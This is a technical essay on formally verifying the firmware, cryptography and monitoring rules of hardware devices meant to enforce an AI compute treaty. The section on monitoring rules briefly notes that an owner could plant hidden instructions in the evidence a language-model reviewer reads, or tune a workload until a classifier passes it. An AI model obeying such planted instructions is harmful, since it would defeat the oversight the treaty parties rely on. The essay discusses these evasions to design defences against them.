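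Formal proofs cover little of Caliptra or OpenTitan. The index of Caliptra's documentation lists proofs for the elliptic-curve circuits, but only test descriptions for the hash circuits, the first mutable code and the runtime. The IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* reports that researchers formally checked how information flows through OpenTitan's one-time-programmable memory, and found and repaired a weakness. Neither project appears to have published a proof that its shipped boot firmware rejects every unsigned image.

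The security firm NCC Group reviewed the ROM, the first mutable code and the runtime of Caliptra 0.9, and its *Caliptra Security Assessment* (2023) reported that the Caliptra team had correctly fixed every finding by mid-October 2023. The code has changed since, and MacDonald and colleagues found that the 295 changes following a March 2026 release included fixes for 34 security-relevant bugs in it. An Amazon-style proof of memory safety would have caught few of these, because Caliptra is written in Rust, which already prevents most memory errors. In 15 of the 34 cases, the code failed to check a caller's permission or a signature properly, or checked data that could change afterwards.

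One bug let firmware for a neighboring controller skip its check during an update because a return value was tested incorrectly, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-5818*. The other is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in the ROM itself. An attacker could bypass secure boot by changing firmware after the ROM had checked it, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The attacker must already control the neighboring controller. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) adds that attestation keeps reporting the hash of the original image. This flaw is especially serious for a treaty because the device would report that it is running code that it isn't. Chips made with the affected ROM versions, 2.1.0 and 2.1.1, would normally keep the flaw for life.

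A proof would catch this flaw only if it took the other controller into account. In DICE*'s memory model, contents change only when the program itself writes to them, so the second read of an image always matches the first. Cook and colleagues model hardware so that a read can return any value, which would expose the flaw if engineers applied the same approach to shared memory. Designers should therefore model all memory outside the guarantee processor this way.

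AI tools can find many such bugs, but they cannot show that none remain. MacDonald and colleagues built Mjolnir, a system of AI agents that searches boot code for flaws using a description of each project's security goals. Maintainers of Caliptra, OpenTitan and a third project confirmed 64 of its findings as new security-relevant bugs, although the count may include repeats because 37 came from repeated scans of the same code. With the better of two AI models, Mjolnir found 17 of the 34 known Caliptra bugs. In five scans with the other model, 16 of 25 distinct issues appeared in only one scan, so a single scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code has no bugs.

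The maintainers also disagreed about what counts as a bug. They gave conflicting answers on 26 of the 56 findings that more than one of them judged, largely because one maintainer cared more about whether an attacker could exploit the flaw on its own and less about missing safeguards. A treaty specification would therefore have to list the safeguards it requires.

### Updates and older versions

Both of the Caliptra flaws described above arose in updates that avoid a full restart. Each of these shortcuts adds a path by which new code can start, and each path needs its own proof. OpenTitan instead writes a request to memory that survives a reset, then restarts, and the second stage carries out the request during boot. A treaty device that reports once an hour has time to restart, so its designers should send every firmware update through the ordinary boot path and prove that path once.

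Rollback protection has to hold across restarts as well. The parties need to prove two things:

```
device runs an image   implies   the required keys signed it
                                 and image.version >= minimum

after any event, including a restart or a power cut,
                                 new minimum >= old minimum
```

OpenTitan shows why the signature check alone does not prevent a return to old firmware. It keeps two copies of the second boot stage, and the ROM first tries the one with the higher security version. If that copy fails its signature check, the ROM tries the other. This lets a device recover from a failed update, but without a minimum version, an owner who preferred the old firmware could damage the new copy and force the device back to the old one.

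The device should raise the minimum firmware version only after the new firmware has started successfully, or a faulty update could leave it with nothing it may run. In OpenTitan, the owner's code requests the increase for the stage that the owner signs. In a treaty device the owner is the inspected party, which may prefer to keep an old flaw available, so the approved update itself should trigger the increase. The proof has to cover a power cut between any two steps. MacDonald and colleagues found that the bugs Mjolnir tended to miss included those involving conditions that must survive a reset, which is another reason to prove this part.

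Chips often store the minimum version in fuses, which they can burn but never restore. The CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the Caliptra project, specifies 128 bits for the firmware's security version. If a chip burns one bit for each increase, it can raise the minimum 128 times. One increase a month would use up the bits in just over ten years, but policy changes every ten minutes, as Dalrymple wants, would use them up in 21 hours. Policy changes therefore need a separate counter. Caliptra also has a fuse that turns the version check off, and the inspecting party would have to confirm that nobody has burned it.

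Signing arrangements also need to change. In OpenTitan, whoever holds the manufacturer's keys can replace the second stage without anyone else's approval. Caliptra comes closer to what a treaty needs, because the CHIPS Alliance specification is meant to give both the manufacturer and the owner control over which firmware runs by requiring a signature from each. Two rival states could take these roles, but a larger group would need the *k*-of-*n* check.

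### Where the kernel's proof begins

The proof of seL4 starts only after the kernel has booted. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C in the 2009 version of the kernel. It left out the other 1,200 lines, which were boot code, and 600 lines of assembly. Gordon and Weinhold wrote in October 2025 that seL4's boot code is not verified, so the gap seems to remain.

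seL4's refinement proof shows that if the kernel's state matches its specification before a kernel call, it still matches afterward. The proof assumes that the boot code produces a matching state to begin with. If a bug in the boot code listed part of the kernel's own memory as free, seL4 would give that memory to the first program, which could then overwrite the kernel. The theorem would not apply to that device, because its assumption about the starting state would be false.

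Engineers could narrow the gap on a treaty device without extending the whole seL4 proof. The boot code is not much longer than the 783 lines that Amazon checked in ten minutes, so a similar check for memory errors looks feasible. A guarantee processor would also have a fixed amount of memory and load the same programs at every boot, so its boot code should always produce the same starting state. Engineers could record that state once in a simulator and use a tool to check whether it meets the conditions the kernel's proof assumes. The result would hold only for that build on that chip, and each treaty party could repeat the check before approving a new build.

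## Selecting and checking the cryptographic code

The boot code, the update check and the signed statements all rely on cryptographic functions, and a flaw in any of these functions would undermine every proof about the code that calls it. General-purpose cryptographic libraries offer dozens of algorithms because they must work with old browsers and servers. A treaty device communicates only with similar devices and the treaty parties, so its designers can include only the algorithms it needs.

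### Five functions

A device needs at most five cryptographic functions. The table gives one reasonable choice for each.

| Function | Choice | If someone breaks it later |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | SHA-3 | A party could prepare two files with the same hash, collect signatures for the harmless one and install the other. |
| Checking signatures on updates | SLH-DSA | One party could forge the others' signatures and install any firmware. |
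| Signing statements | ML-DSA | The inspected party could forge statements of compliance. Those already in the inspecting party's hands would keep their value. |
| Encryption between devices | AES-GCM, with ML-KEM to deliver the keys | Anyone who had recorded the traffic could read it, even years later. |
| Random numbers | SHA-3, applied to hardware noise and a secret contribution from each state | Someone who could predict the numbers would know the device's keys, and its output would look normal. |

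These are all standards from NIST, the US standards agency. SHA-3 suits this list because ML-DSA, ML-KEM and one version of SLH-DSA already use its core operation, so a single proved hash function could serve the whole device. If the parties used SHA-256, as Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode does, they would have to prove a second function.

A device that only signs statements can leave out encryption. Devices that track a training run across many chips need it, and Petrie and Aarne propose AES-GCM. Each guarantee processor picks a random session key and sends it to approved neighbors, encrypted with each neighbor's public key. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all 900 gigabytes a second on an Nvidia H100's fastest links would take about 3% of the chip's computing power.

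AES-GCM uses a *nonce*, a number that must be different for every message under the same key. Repeating a nonce can let an attacker forge messages. A simple counter supplies the nonces, so it must again be wide enough not to run out. A device that sends 4-kilobyte packets at 900 gigabytes a second would exhaust a 32-bit counter in about 20 seconds, while a 64-bit counter would last more than 2,000 years.

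### Signatures that have to outlast quantum computers

Most signatures today use elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could forge them. The case against elliptic curves became stronger in December 2026. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), from a security newsletter, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed finding cryptographic weaknesses with unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected algorithms but said the flaws do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on P-256, a common elliptic curve, on March 15, 2027. A treaty device designed now should not depend on elliptic curves.

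ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, relies on problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on the structured type of lattice that ML-DSA and ML-KEM use. A group of outside cryptographers assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For the key sizes in the standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. But the computation it needs grows much more slowly with key size than cryptographers had expected, and CIRG thinks someone will probably improve the attack soon. The group advises using the highest security level, combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, and making each scheme easy to replace.

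That last piece of advice cannot be applied to code in permanent memory. A signature check stored there should depend on as few assumptions as possible, which favors SLH-DSA. Its security depends only on a hash function, and the device already relies on one. The underlying idea dates from the 1970s. SLH-DSA signatures take a long time to create, and at the highest security level they are 30 to 50 kilobytes, compared with 4.6 for ML-DSA. This matters little for an update that arrives every few months, and the device only has to check signatures, which is almost entirely hashing.

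Newer schemes are riskier. HAWK, a lattice-based candidate for a future standard, had survived two years of expert review when an Anthropic model found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack reduced the work needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. The same project improved attacks on AES reduced from 10 rounds to 7, but the full cipher remains unbroken.

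ML-DSA remains a good choice for the device's own statements, because its code can go in firmware that the parties can replace. It produces shorter signatures much faster, and several projects have proofs for it. The parties should insist on its deterministic mode, because the randomized one would let a malicious signer hide data in the signatures. Signatures from both modes pass the same check, so an outsider can't tell which mode a device uses without a proof about its code.

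ML-DSA's signing time also varies. The signer discards any attempt that would reveal something about the key and tries again, making about four attempts on average at the highest security level. The device should therefore hold each finished signature until a fixed moment, so that its timing does not reveal the number of attempts.

### What the proofs have to show

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) sorts most bugs in cryptographic libraries into three groups: wrong results, memory errors, and leaks through side channels such as timing. Proofs about cryptographic code aim to rule out these kinds of bugs.

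*Correct results* means that the code gives the output the standard specifies for every input. A typical bug is a lost carry when the code adds numbers too long for one machine word. Such a bug may affect so few inputs that random tests never find it.

*Memory safety* is the property that Amazon's engineers proved for their boot code.

Tao and colleagues proved that their boot code has *secret-independent timing*, which means that an attacker cannot learn a secret from how long the code takes to run. If a device compares a 16-byte authentication code with the correct one and stops at the first wrong byte, an attacker who measures the time can find the bytes one by one in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, instead of up to 2¹²⁸.

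The update check handles only public data, so it needs just the first two properties. Signing and decryption need all three.

### From machine arithmetic to the standard

Most of the arithmetic in ML-DSA takes place modulo the prime *q* = 8,380,417. The code multiplies two numbers below *q* and keeps the remainder after division by *q*. The definition takes one line, but fast code avoids the division because on many processors its duration depends on the numbers. A simple alternative uses the fact that 2²³ = *q* + 8,191:

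```c
#define Q 8380417

uint32_t mul_mod_q(uint32_t a, uint32_t b) {
    uint64_t x = (uint64_t) a * b;
    x = (x >> 23) * 8191 + (x & 0x7FFFFF);
    x = (x >> 23) * 8191 + (x & 0x7FFFFF);
    x = (x >> 23) * 8191 + (x & 0x7FFFFF);
    uint64_t d = x - Q;
    return d + (Q & -(d >> 63));
}
```

The specification is that for all *a* and *b* below *q*, the function returns *ab* mod *q*. The proof has three steps:

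1. **The remainder stays the same.** Each of the three repeated lines splits *x* into a high part *h* and the low 23 bits *l*, so that *x* = 2²³*h* + *l* = (*q* + 8,191)*h* + *l*. The line replaces *x* with 8,191*h* + *l*, which is *x* − *qh*. Subtracting a multiple of *q* does not change the remainder.
2. **The number becomes small enough.** The first product is below 2⁴⁶, so it fits in 64 bits. After the three lines, *x* is at most 8,454,135, which is less than 2*q*.
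3. **The last two lines subtract *q* if *x* is at least *q*.** The result then lies between 0 and *q* − 1. Only one number in that range has the right remainder, so the result equals *ab* mod *q*.

For example, if *a* and *b* are both *q* − 1, the answer must be 1, because (−1)² = 1. *x* goes from 70,231,372,333,056 to 68,576,952,312, then 67,043,337, then 8,380,418. Subtracting *q* gives 1. The function has no branches or table lookups, so its source code also meets the timing requirement.

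If a programmer forgot the last subtraction, the function would still be right for about 99.7% of random inputs. For the rest, it would return a number slightly too large, which the next function might not be able to handle. Apple found a similar error while verifying its ML-DSA code. A missing step could, in rare cases, let numbers exceed their expected range and corrupt the output, and the existing tests did not detect it.

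Production code usually uses a faster method, Montgomery multiplication, but the proof has the same structure. Elliptic-curve arithmetic uses primes of around 256 bits, so each number takes up several machine words and the proof also has to track the carries between them.

Verifying a complete algorithm requires combining many such proofs. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the top layer, which links the code to the published standard. Engineers copy the standard into the proof language Lean almost line by line, so that a cryptographer can compare the two. They also run this copy on official test cases to catch transcription errors. The tool Aeneas then translates the Rust code into Lean, and the engineers prove that the translated code gives the same results as the standard. Apple's proof that its ML-KEM and ML-DSA code matches the standards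 took more than 50,000 steps.

### Where to get verified code

Bhargavan, who works on HACL* and libcrux, describes what the proofs of both cover. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, by the Amazon engineers Kostic and Chapman (2026), does the same for Amazon's code. The table compares the main projects.

| Project | Language | Proof tool | What the proofs cover | Where it runs |
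|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACL* and EverCrypt | F*, translated to C, and some assembly | F* and Vale | Correct results and memory safety for hashes, ciphers and elliptic curves | Firefox, Linux |
| Fiat-Crypto | C and other languages, generated by a proved program | Rocq (formerly Coq) | Correct arithmetic modulo large primes | Google's BoringSSL, the Go language's standard library |
| s2n-bignum | Arm and x86 assembly | HOL Light | All three properties, for arithmetic on large numbers | AWS-LC, Amazon's cryptographic library |
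| mlkem-native and mldsa-native | C, with assembly for the slowest parts | CBMC for C, HOL Light for assembly | Memory and type safety for the C code, all three properties for the assembly | AWS-LC |
| Apple corecrypto | C and Arm assembly | SAW and Isabelle | Correct results for ML-KEM and ML-DSA | More than 2.5 billion Apple devices |
| Microsoft SymCrypt | Rust | Lean, through Aeneas | Correct results and safety for ML-KEM and SHA-3 | Windows preview builds |
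| libcrux | Rust, partly generated from HACL* | F*, through a translator called hax | Many core parts of ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Pre-release, but Signal's messaging encryption has used it |

Libraries described as "verified" come with different guarantees. For mldsa-native, the proofs of correct results apply to assembly routines for Arm and x86 processors. A guarantee processor with a RISC-V chip, which seL4's proofs are a reason to choose, could not run those routines. It would run the C code, for which Kostic and Chapman list only proofs of memory and type safety. Apple's proofs cover correct results for portable C, but Apple tests for leaks rather than proving their absence, trusts the compiler, and publishes some of the proofs under a restrictive license.

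Unlike phones and servers, treaty devices might sign only once an hour, so the parties can accept slow, plain code and leave out the assembly. SymCrypt's SHA-3 and ML-KEM look like the best starting point, because their proofs are complete and Lean checks them with a small core that each state can examine. Microsoft is still extending the method to ML-DSA and AES-GCM. The projects in the table concentrate on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so the parties would probably have to commission their own proof for SLH-DSA, though the SHA-3 proof would already cover much of the work.

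*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) discusses a loop in ML-KEM that turns hash output into random-looking numbers below 3,329. The loop splits every three bytes into two 12-bit candidates and keeps those that are small enough, about 81%. Nothing in the code guarantees that the loop ends, because a hash could in principle keep producing candidates that are too large, which complicates the proof. A device that must answer on time should cap the number of tries at a level that honest runs would practically never reach.

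### The dispute over libcrux

In February 2026 Symbolic Software, the firm of the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, began publishing flaws in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Cryspen, the company that developed libcrux, had marketed it as formally verified. (In June 2026 Cryspen spun off its cryptographic engineering work as CE Labs, the name that appears in Symbolic Software's posts.)

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 flaws, nine of them in code that had no proof, such as the wrappers through which other programs call the library. One of the nine made hpke-rs reuse nonces because a 32-bit counter wrapped around to zero. Another, which appeared only on some types of processor, caused decryption failures in Signal. The remaining four flaws were in the specifications and proofs.

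One of those four concerns the step in ML-KEM that expands a compressed number *x* of *d* bits back to a number below 3,329. The standard multiplies *x* by 3,329, divides by 2^*d* and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round a division correctly, the code adds half the divisor first:

```
standard        (3329 * x + 2^(d-1)) / 2^d     rounded down
specification   (3329 * x + 1664)    / 2^d     rounded down
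```

The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down. It belongs in the reverse operation, which divides by 3,329, and someone apparently copied it from there. With *d* = 1 and *x* = 0, the standard gives 0 but the specification gives 832.

The Rust code was correct, so a proof comparing it with this specification should have failed. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) explains why nobody noticed. The project's build settings made the proof tool accept that module without checking it, although the project's documentation listed the module as fully verified. The settings also made the tool accept, unchecked, a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit.

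Bhargavan replied to the first findings on February 12. He acknowledged two of the bugs, said both were in unverified parts, and wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He added that HACL* had shown the same pattern over nine years. Its developers twice had to correct a specification, but most bugs were in the 1,800 lines of unproved C around the verified code. He said that Cryspen was rewriting its documentation to state its guarantees more precisely. Symbolic Software responded by publishing the specification errors. Cryspen has since credited Kobeissi with two of the fixes, and it promises in its *Security Policy* to issue an advisory for every release that fixes a bug.

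Bhargavan's narrow claim seems correct, because none of the 13 flaws appears to be a wrong result from code whose proof a tool had checked. But the documentation called more code verified than the proofs covered, as Symbolic Software argued. Bhargavan also wrote that every change to the code must pass verification again before the team accepts it, but Symbolic Software searched the project and found no automatic check that ever turned on the skipped proofs. Symbolic Software later released a rival to hpke-rs, so it is not neutral, but anyone can check the arithmetic in its examples.

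Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) then examined hax, which translates Rust into F* for the proofs. Its examples are short programs written to expose gaps in the translation, not bugs in libcrux. One signs with ML-DSA, retrying in a loop as the standard requires. By default, hax translated such loops into a form F* could prove nothing about, so the proofs could not rule out a program that kept exactly the attempts it should have rejected. If a signer skipped the rejection step, an attacker could recover the key from about 1,000 signatures. Another example rotates the bits of a number. The proof library specified only that the result is a 32-bit number, so a cipher that rotated by 15 places instead of 16 would also pass.

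Each rival state can guard against most of this by rerunning every proof from the beginning with no module skipped, printing the list of statements that the tool accepted without proof, and running the specification on the official test cases. The test cases alone would probably have exposed the rounding error. Kobeissi found the same types of gap in Amazon's verified library, but Amazon documents them better and runs its proofs automatically. Kostic and Chapman's project keeps a file on whether the specifications match the requirements, the models match real systems, and the proof tools are sound.

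### Constants that a proof takes for granted

A proof compares code with a standard, so it cannot detect a weakness that someone built into the standard. The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardized in 2006 and withdrew in 2014. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number gives another point on the curve, and recovering that number from the two points is practically impossible. If the generator's secret state is *s*, then

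```
output       =  x-coordinate of s·Q, without its top 16 bits
next state   =  x-coordinate of s·P
```

Suppose the person who chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *d*·*Q*. Given one output, that person can reconstruct the point *s*·*Q* by trying all 65,536 values of the missing bits. Multiplying that point by *d* gives *d*·*s*·*Q* = *s*·*P*, which reveals the next state and therefore every later output, though the outputs still look random to anyone who doesn't know *d*.

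The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the points without showing how it had chosen them. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) states as fact that the agency inserted a backdoor, while Aarne and Petrie describe this as speculation. Either way, anyone who knew *d* could predict the output of a Dual_EC_DRBG implementation, even if the implementation had been proven correct, memory-safe and free of timing leaks.

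The same agency also supplied the *seeds* of NIST's elliptic curves, including P-256. A seed is an arbitrary number whose hash determines one of the curve's parameters. Hashing stops anyone from choosing the parameter directly, but the agency could have tried many seeds until one gave a curve with a secret weakness, and for more than 25 years nobody outside the agency could rule this out.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) settled most of the question of how the NIST curve seeds were generated in October. They came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, initialized with the time on the computer's clock. Valsorda reproduced the result with his own program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The P-256 seed, for example, came from a run started on August 16, 1997, at 01:52:34 UTC.

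Valsorda then calculated how many curves the agency could have chosen from. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the agency had picked the best of the first 16 suitable curves for each second, it would have had only about a billion choices, or 2³⁰. The most serious proposal for how it might have hidden a weakness needed about 2⁷⁰ choices. About half of the valid seeds in these runs never appeared in the standard, and nobody has explained why, but allowing 16 curves per second is more than enough to account for them.

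Treaty parties can apply the same test to every constant in their device by asking how many alternatives its author could have tried. This is another reason to choose SLH-DSA, which adds almost no constants to those of its hash function. ML-DSA generates its large table of numbers from a fresh public seed for each key, so there is no single table to rig.

A state that still distrusts American standards could ask for its own algorithms as well. China, for instance, has a national hash standard called SM3. If the signers sign both a SHA-3 hash and an SM3 hash of each update, a forger would need two files that match under both hashes. This adds a second hash function to implement, prove correct and audit.

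## Adding monitoring rules without enlarging the trusted code

Signatures determine who may add a rule to a treaty device, but how much the parties must audit afterward depends on what the rule requires. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations, and the parties later decide that any run above 10²⁵ operations must first pass a safety test. A device that already counts operations needs one more comparison and a check of the tester's signature. If the parties instead want to ban reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task, the device must distinguish it from other kinds of training, which it has never had to do.

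A monitoring rule consists of a measurement and a decision based on it. The decision may take one line of code. The measurement code has to read the workload, so the inspecting party will worry that it misses something and the inspected party will worry that it leaks information. Designers can keep the trusted code small by choosing a few measurements early, formally verifying the measurement code once, and afterward changing only the decisions.

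### Ranking the rules

The table lists six kinds of rule, starting with the one that needs the least trusted code.

| Rule | What the device measures | Trusted code it adds | What a proof could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-limited licence | Elapsed time | A comparison with an expiry date | The chip stops when the licence expires, and not earlier |
| Location check | Arrival times of signed satellite signals | Signature checks and position arithmetic | The position follows from the signals received |
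| Compute count | Operations on each chip, and all data passing between chips | A log, a merging step and encrypted links | The total is never too low |
| Record of all operations | Every calculation and data transfer | A language for describing operations, spot checks and shared analysis | The checked entries match the chip's results |
| Classifier of workload type | Power, memory use and traffic patterns | A trained model and the code that runs it | The code runs the model correctly |
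| Language-model reviewer | Program code and usage records | Billions of learned numbers and the software that runs them | The software runs the model correctly |

A licence check is short, but it needs a trustworthy source of time. Petrie and Aarne consider a protected clock or a counter of the chip's processing cycles. A cycle counter advances only while the chip runs, so an owner could leave chips idle and save up permitted time for later. They suggest usage reports to address this.

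The location check uses the satellite signals that Dalrymple proposes, which reach the device through an antenna. An owner could leave the antenna at the declared site and forward its signals through optical fiber to chips elsewhere. Forwarding them 1,000 kilometers delays them by about 5 milliseconds. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by roughly one part in a million, so within an hour and a half its error would be as large as that delay. The location code is fairly short, but it needs a much better clock than most devices have.

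The last two rules in the table differ from the others because nobody can write an exact specification for their answers. A proof can show that the code runs a classifier correctly, but not that the classifier is right to call a workload reinforcement learning. Petrie and Aarne expect both false alarms and missed violations. An owner with a copy of the classifier could keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passed. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but a state is unlikely to accept a secret program on its own chips. A language model could examine more kinds of evidence, but the owner could hide instructions for the model in that evidence.

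### Counting operations across many chips

In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, the guarantee processor beside each chip keeps a log with one number for every chip that contributed to its data. It attaches this log to any data it sends. When it receives data, it compares the attached log with its own and keeps the higher number for each chip.

The table applies this to their example of two chips, here called A and B.

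| Event | A's log | B's log | Single running totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 3,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 5,000; B: 3,000 |

Adding up A's final log gives the correct total of 3,000, whereas the single running total counts A's own 2,000 twice.

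Keeping the higher of the two running totals, instead of adding them, would fix this example but undercount the work in others. If A performs 2,000 operations, B independently performs 1,000, and a third chip combines their results, the higher total is 2,000, although 3,000 operations went into the result. This error is worse for the inspecting party because it hides work.

The code for the logs is short:

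```python
def receive(log, incoming):
    for chip, count in incoming.items():
        log[chip] = max(log.get(chip, 0), count)

def compliant(log, limit):
    return sum(log.values()) < limit
```

Taking the `max` of two entries is correct because each chip performs its operations in sequence. An entry of 2,000 for chip A stands for the first 2,000 operations on A. If another log has 1,500 for A, those operations are among the same 2,000, so the two logs together cover the first 2,000.

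The order in which logs arrive does not matter, because for any counts *a*, *b* and *c*:

```
max(a, b) = max(b, a)
max(max(a, b), c) = max(a, max(b, c))
max(a, a) = a
```

Merging logs from three chips therefore gives the same result in any order, and merging the same log again changes nothing. Merging never changes a chip's entry for itself, because only that chip can increase the entry, so a copy that comes back from elsewhere cannot be higher.

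The parties need to prove that, for every piece of data *x* and every chip *s*:

```
operations on s that x depends on  <=  entry for s in x's log
                                   <=  operations on s so far
```

The first inequality protects the inspecting party from a total that is too low, and the second protects the inspected party from a total that includes work that never happened. The proof goes through the events one at a time. When a chip computes, its own entry rises by the number of operations it performs, so both inequalities still hold. When a chip merges two logs, the combined data depends on no more of *s*'s operations than the higher entry covers, and that entry is a current or past value of *s*'s own count. The sum must also not wrap around, and a 128-bit total is large enough for a million 96-bit entries.

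A chip may start sending a result before it has finished computing it, and later operations could then affect data whose log has already been sent. Petrie and Aarne would add an allowance to the chip's entry in advance and stop the transfer if the chip exceeded it. The second inequality then has to include the allowance. The error does not build up as data moves around the cluster, because receivers keep the higher number instead of adding the two.

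### What the count takes for granted

The theorem covers how devices combine the counts, but assumes that each chip's count is accurate. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking this count from the chip's performance counters, from the code it runs, or from an estimate based on power use. If every chip reported only a tenth of its work, the merging code would add the false counts correctly, and the total would be a tenth of the true figure.

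The theorem also assumes that all data passes through the guarantee processors and that nobody can alter a log in transit. The count can miss discarded work too. If 100 chips each try to generate useful training examples and only one succeeds and sends its result, the work of the other 99 never appears in the final log.

Data from outside the cluster is a larger gap. An owner could train a model up to the limit, save it, and load it into a "new" run as ordinary input. Petrie and Aarne would have the device record a hash of all outside data. An auditor could then confirm that a person had written the data, or the rules could require the hash to be several months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait between runs, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs and more than two years of waiting.

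### Recording every operation

The parties could use a record of every operation to answer many questions, including some they have not yet thought of, whereas a compute count would let them answer only one. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip starts about ten programs a second and that describing each one takes about a kilobyte. A cluster of 100,000 chips would therefore produce about 1 gigabyte of records a second, while a compute log would take up about 3 megabytes in total. With a million chips, the record would grow by 10 gigabytes a second, faster than a solid-state drive can store it.

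Storing the record is easier if each device keeps only its own part. One chip would produce about 78 gigabytes in 90 days, which fits on a cheap drive. Combining 100,000 such records to check a rule about the whole run is difficult, because the devices would need trusted code for sharing the analysis among them and for handling chips that fail partway through.

The record also has to be true, and a guarantee processor could check this by recomputing a random part of each result and comparing it with the chip's answer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the description language and this checking system would take 20 person-years of work, and that tools to translate existing programs into the language would take another four.

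Another option is to let developers use the chip only through a fixed set of functions, which would make some forbidden workloads impossible to write. But those functions would become part of the trusted code, and Petrie and Aarne warn that existing AI libraries, which could supply them, were not written with security in mind.

### Where Rice's theorem applies

Rice's theorem limits how reliably a device can detect programs that will break a rule and refuse them before they run. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

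If a checker could always tell whether a program will ever train a forbidden model, it could also tell whether any program ever finishes, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 no algorithm can do. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P and then trains the forbidden model. The new program breaks the rule exactly when P finishes, so checking it for a violation would reveal whether P finishes. Real chips have finite memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but checking every possible state of that memory is infeasible.

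Despite the theorem, a device can refuse programs it cannot analyze, though this blocks some permitted work. A device could also accept only programs that declare all their operations in advance. Petrie and Aarne point out that this excludes *mixture-of-experts* models, in which the data determines which parts of the model run.

Recording the operations that a chip actually performs avoids the problem. The record is a finite list, without branches or unfinished loops, so a program can add up its entries. To enforce a compute limit, the device can keep a running total and stop the chip at the limit, without having to predict anything. A rule against reinforcement learning would still need an exact definition of reinforcement learning, which a complete record does not provide.

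### Four ways to admit a new rule

| Method | What auditors examine again | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Signed parameter within a proved range | The new value | A new kind of rule |
| Small rule language with a verified interpreter | The text of the rule | Anything that needs a new measurement or an operation missing from the language |
| Code that arrives with its own proof | The rule, but not its safety | Rules whose safety nobody can prove |
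| Full firmware update | The changed code and specification, and the proofs that depend on them | Anything the hardware cannot measure |

As with the counter's limit, a proof about a parameter covers every value in its range, so the parties need only agree on the new number. Parameters also offer a simple way to provide the updates Dalrymple wants, which would permanently rule out certain future policies. The device could store a minimum for the compute limit that updates could raise but never lower. The proof would resemble the one for rollback protection.

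A full update allows the widest range of rules, but it is the slowest option, and re-proving the code can take far more work than changing it. Aarne and Petrie propose that each version expire after one to three months. Every device could lock if negotiations over the next version fail, so they would let some of the approving states extend the current version. If a single signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers.

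### A small language for rules

In a rule language, the parties write each rule as a short text, and a fixed program called an interpreter applies it. Amazon's Cedar is a language for deciding who may do what in an application. A treaty rule in Cedar could look like this:

```
permit(principal, action, resource);

forbid(principal, action == Action::"SaveModel", resource)
when {
    resource.teraOperations > 10000000000000 &&
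    !resource.passedSafetyTest
};
```

The first statement allows everything, and the second stops anyone from saving a model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train and has not passed a safety test. Cedar's integers have 64 bits, too few to hold 10²⁵, so the example counts in units of 10¹² operations.

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe a 1,673-line Lean model of the language, with 5,714 lines of proofs. They proved that a matching `forbid` always overrides a `permit`, that the system denies any request that no `permit` covers, and that every evaluation finishes. They also proved that rule order never affects the decision, so no treaty party could change a decision by reordering the rules.

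These proofs apply to the model, but Amazon's customers use a separate program of 15,693 lines of Rust, which the company tests against the model with millions of random inputs a day. Testing had found 21 bugs by the time of the paper, and work on the proofs had found four more. The team decided against using code generated from Lean because few programmers know the language and a compiler bug could create security holes. A treaty device has less need for convenient libraries. Speed is no obstacle either, since the Lean model took a median of 6 microseconds per decision in the team's tests, compared with 10 for the Rust program. The parties could reasonably run the proved model, though the software that Lean programs need to run would then become part of the trusted code.

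They would also have to change how Cedar treats errors. Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation, so an error in a `forbid` rule would let the workload through. Cedar's validator catches type errors beforehand, but not others such as arithmetic overflow. Blocking the workload whenever a rule causes an error would instead favor the inspecting party, so the treaty has to specify what happens after an error.

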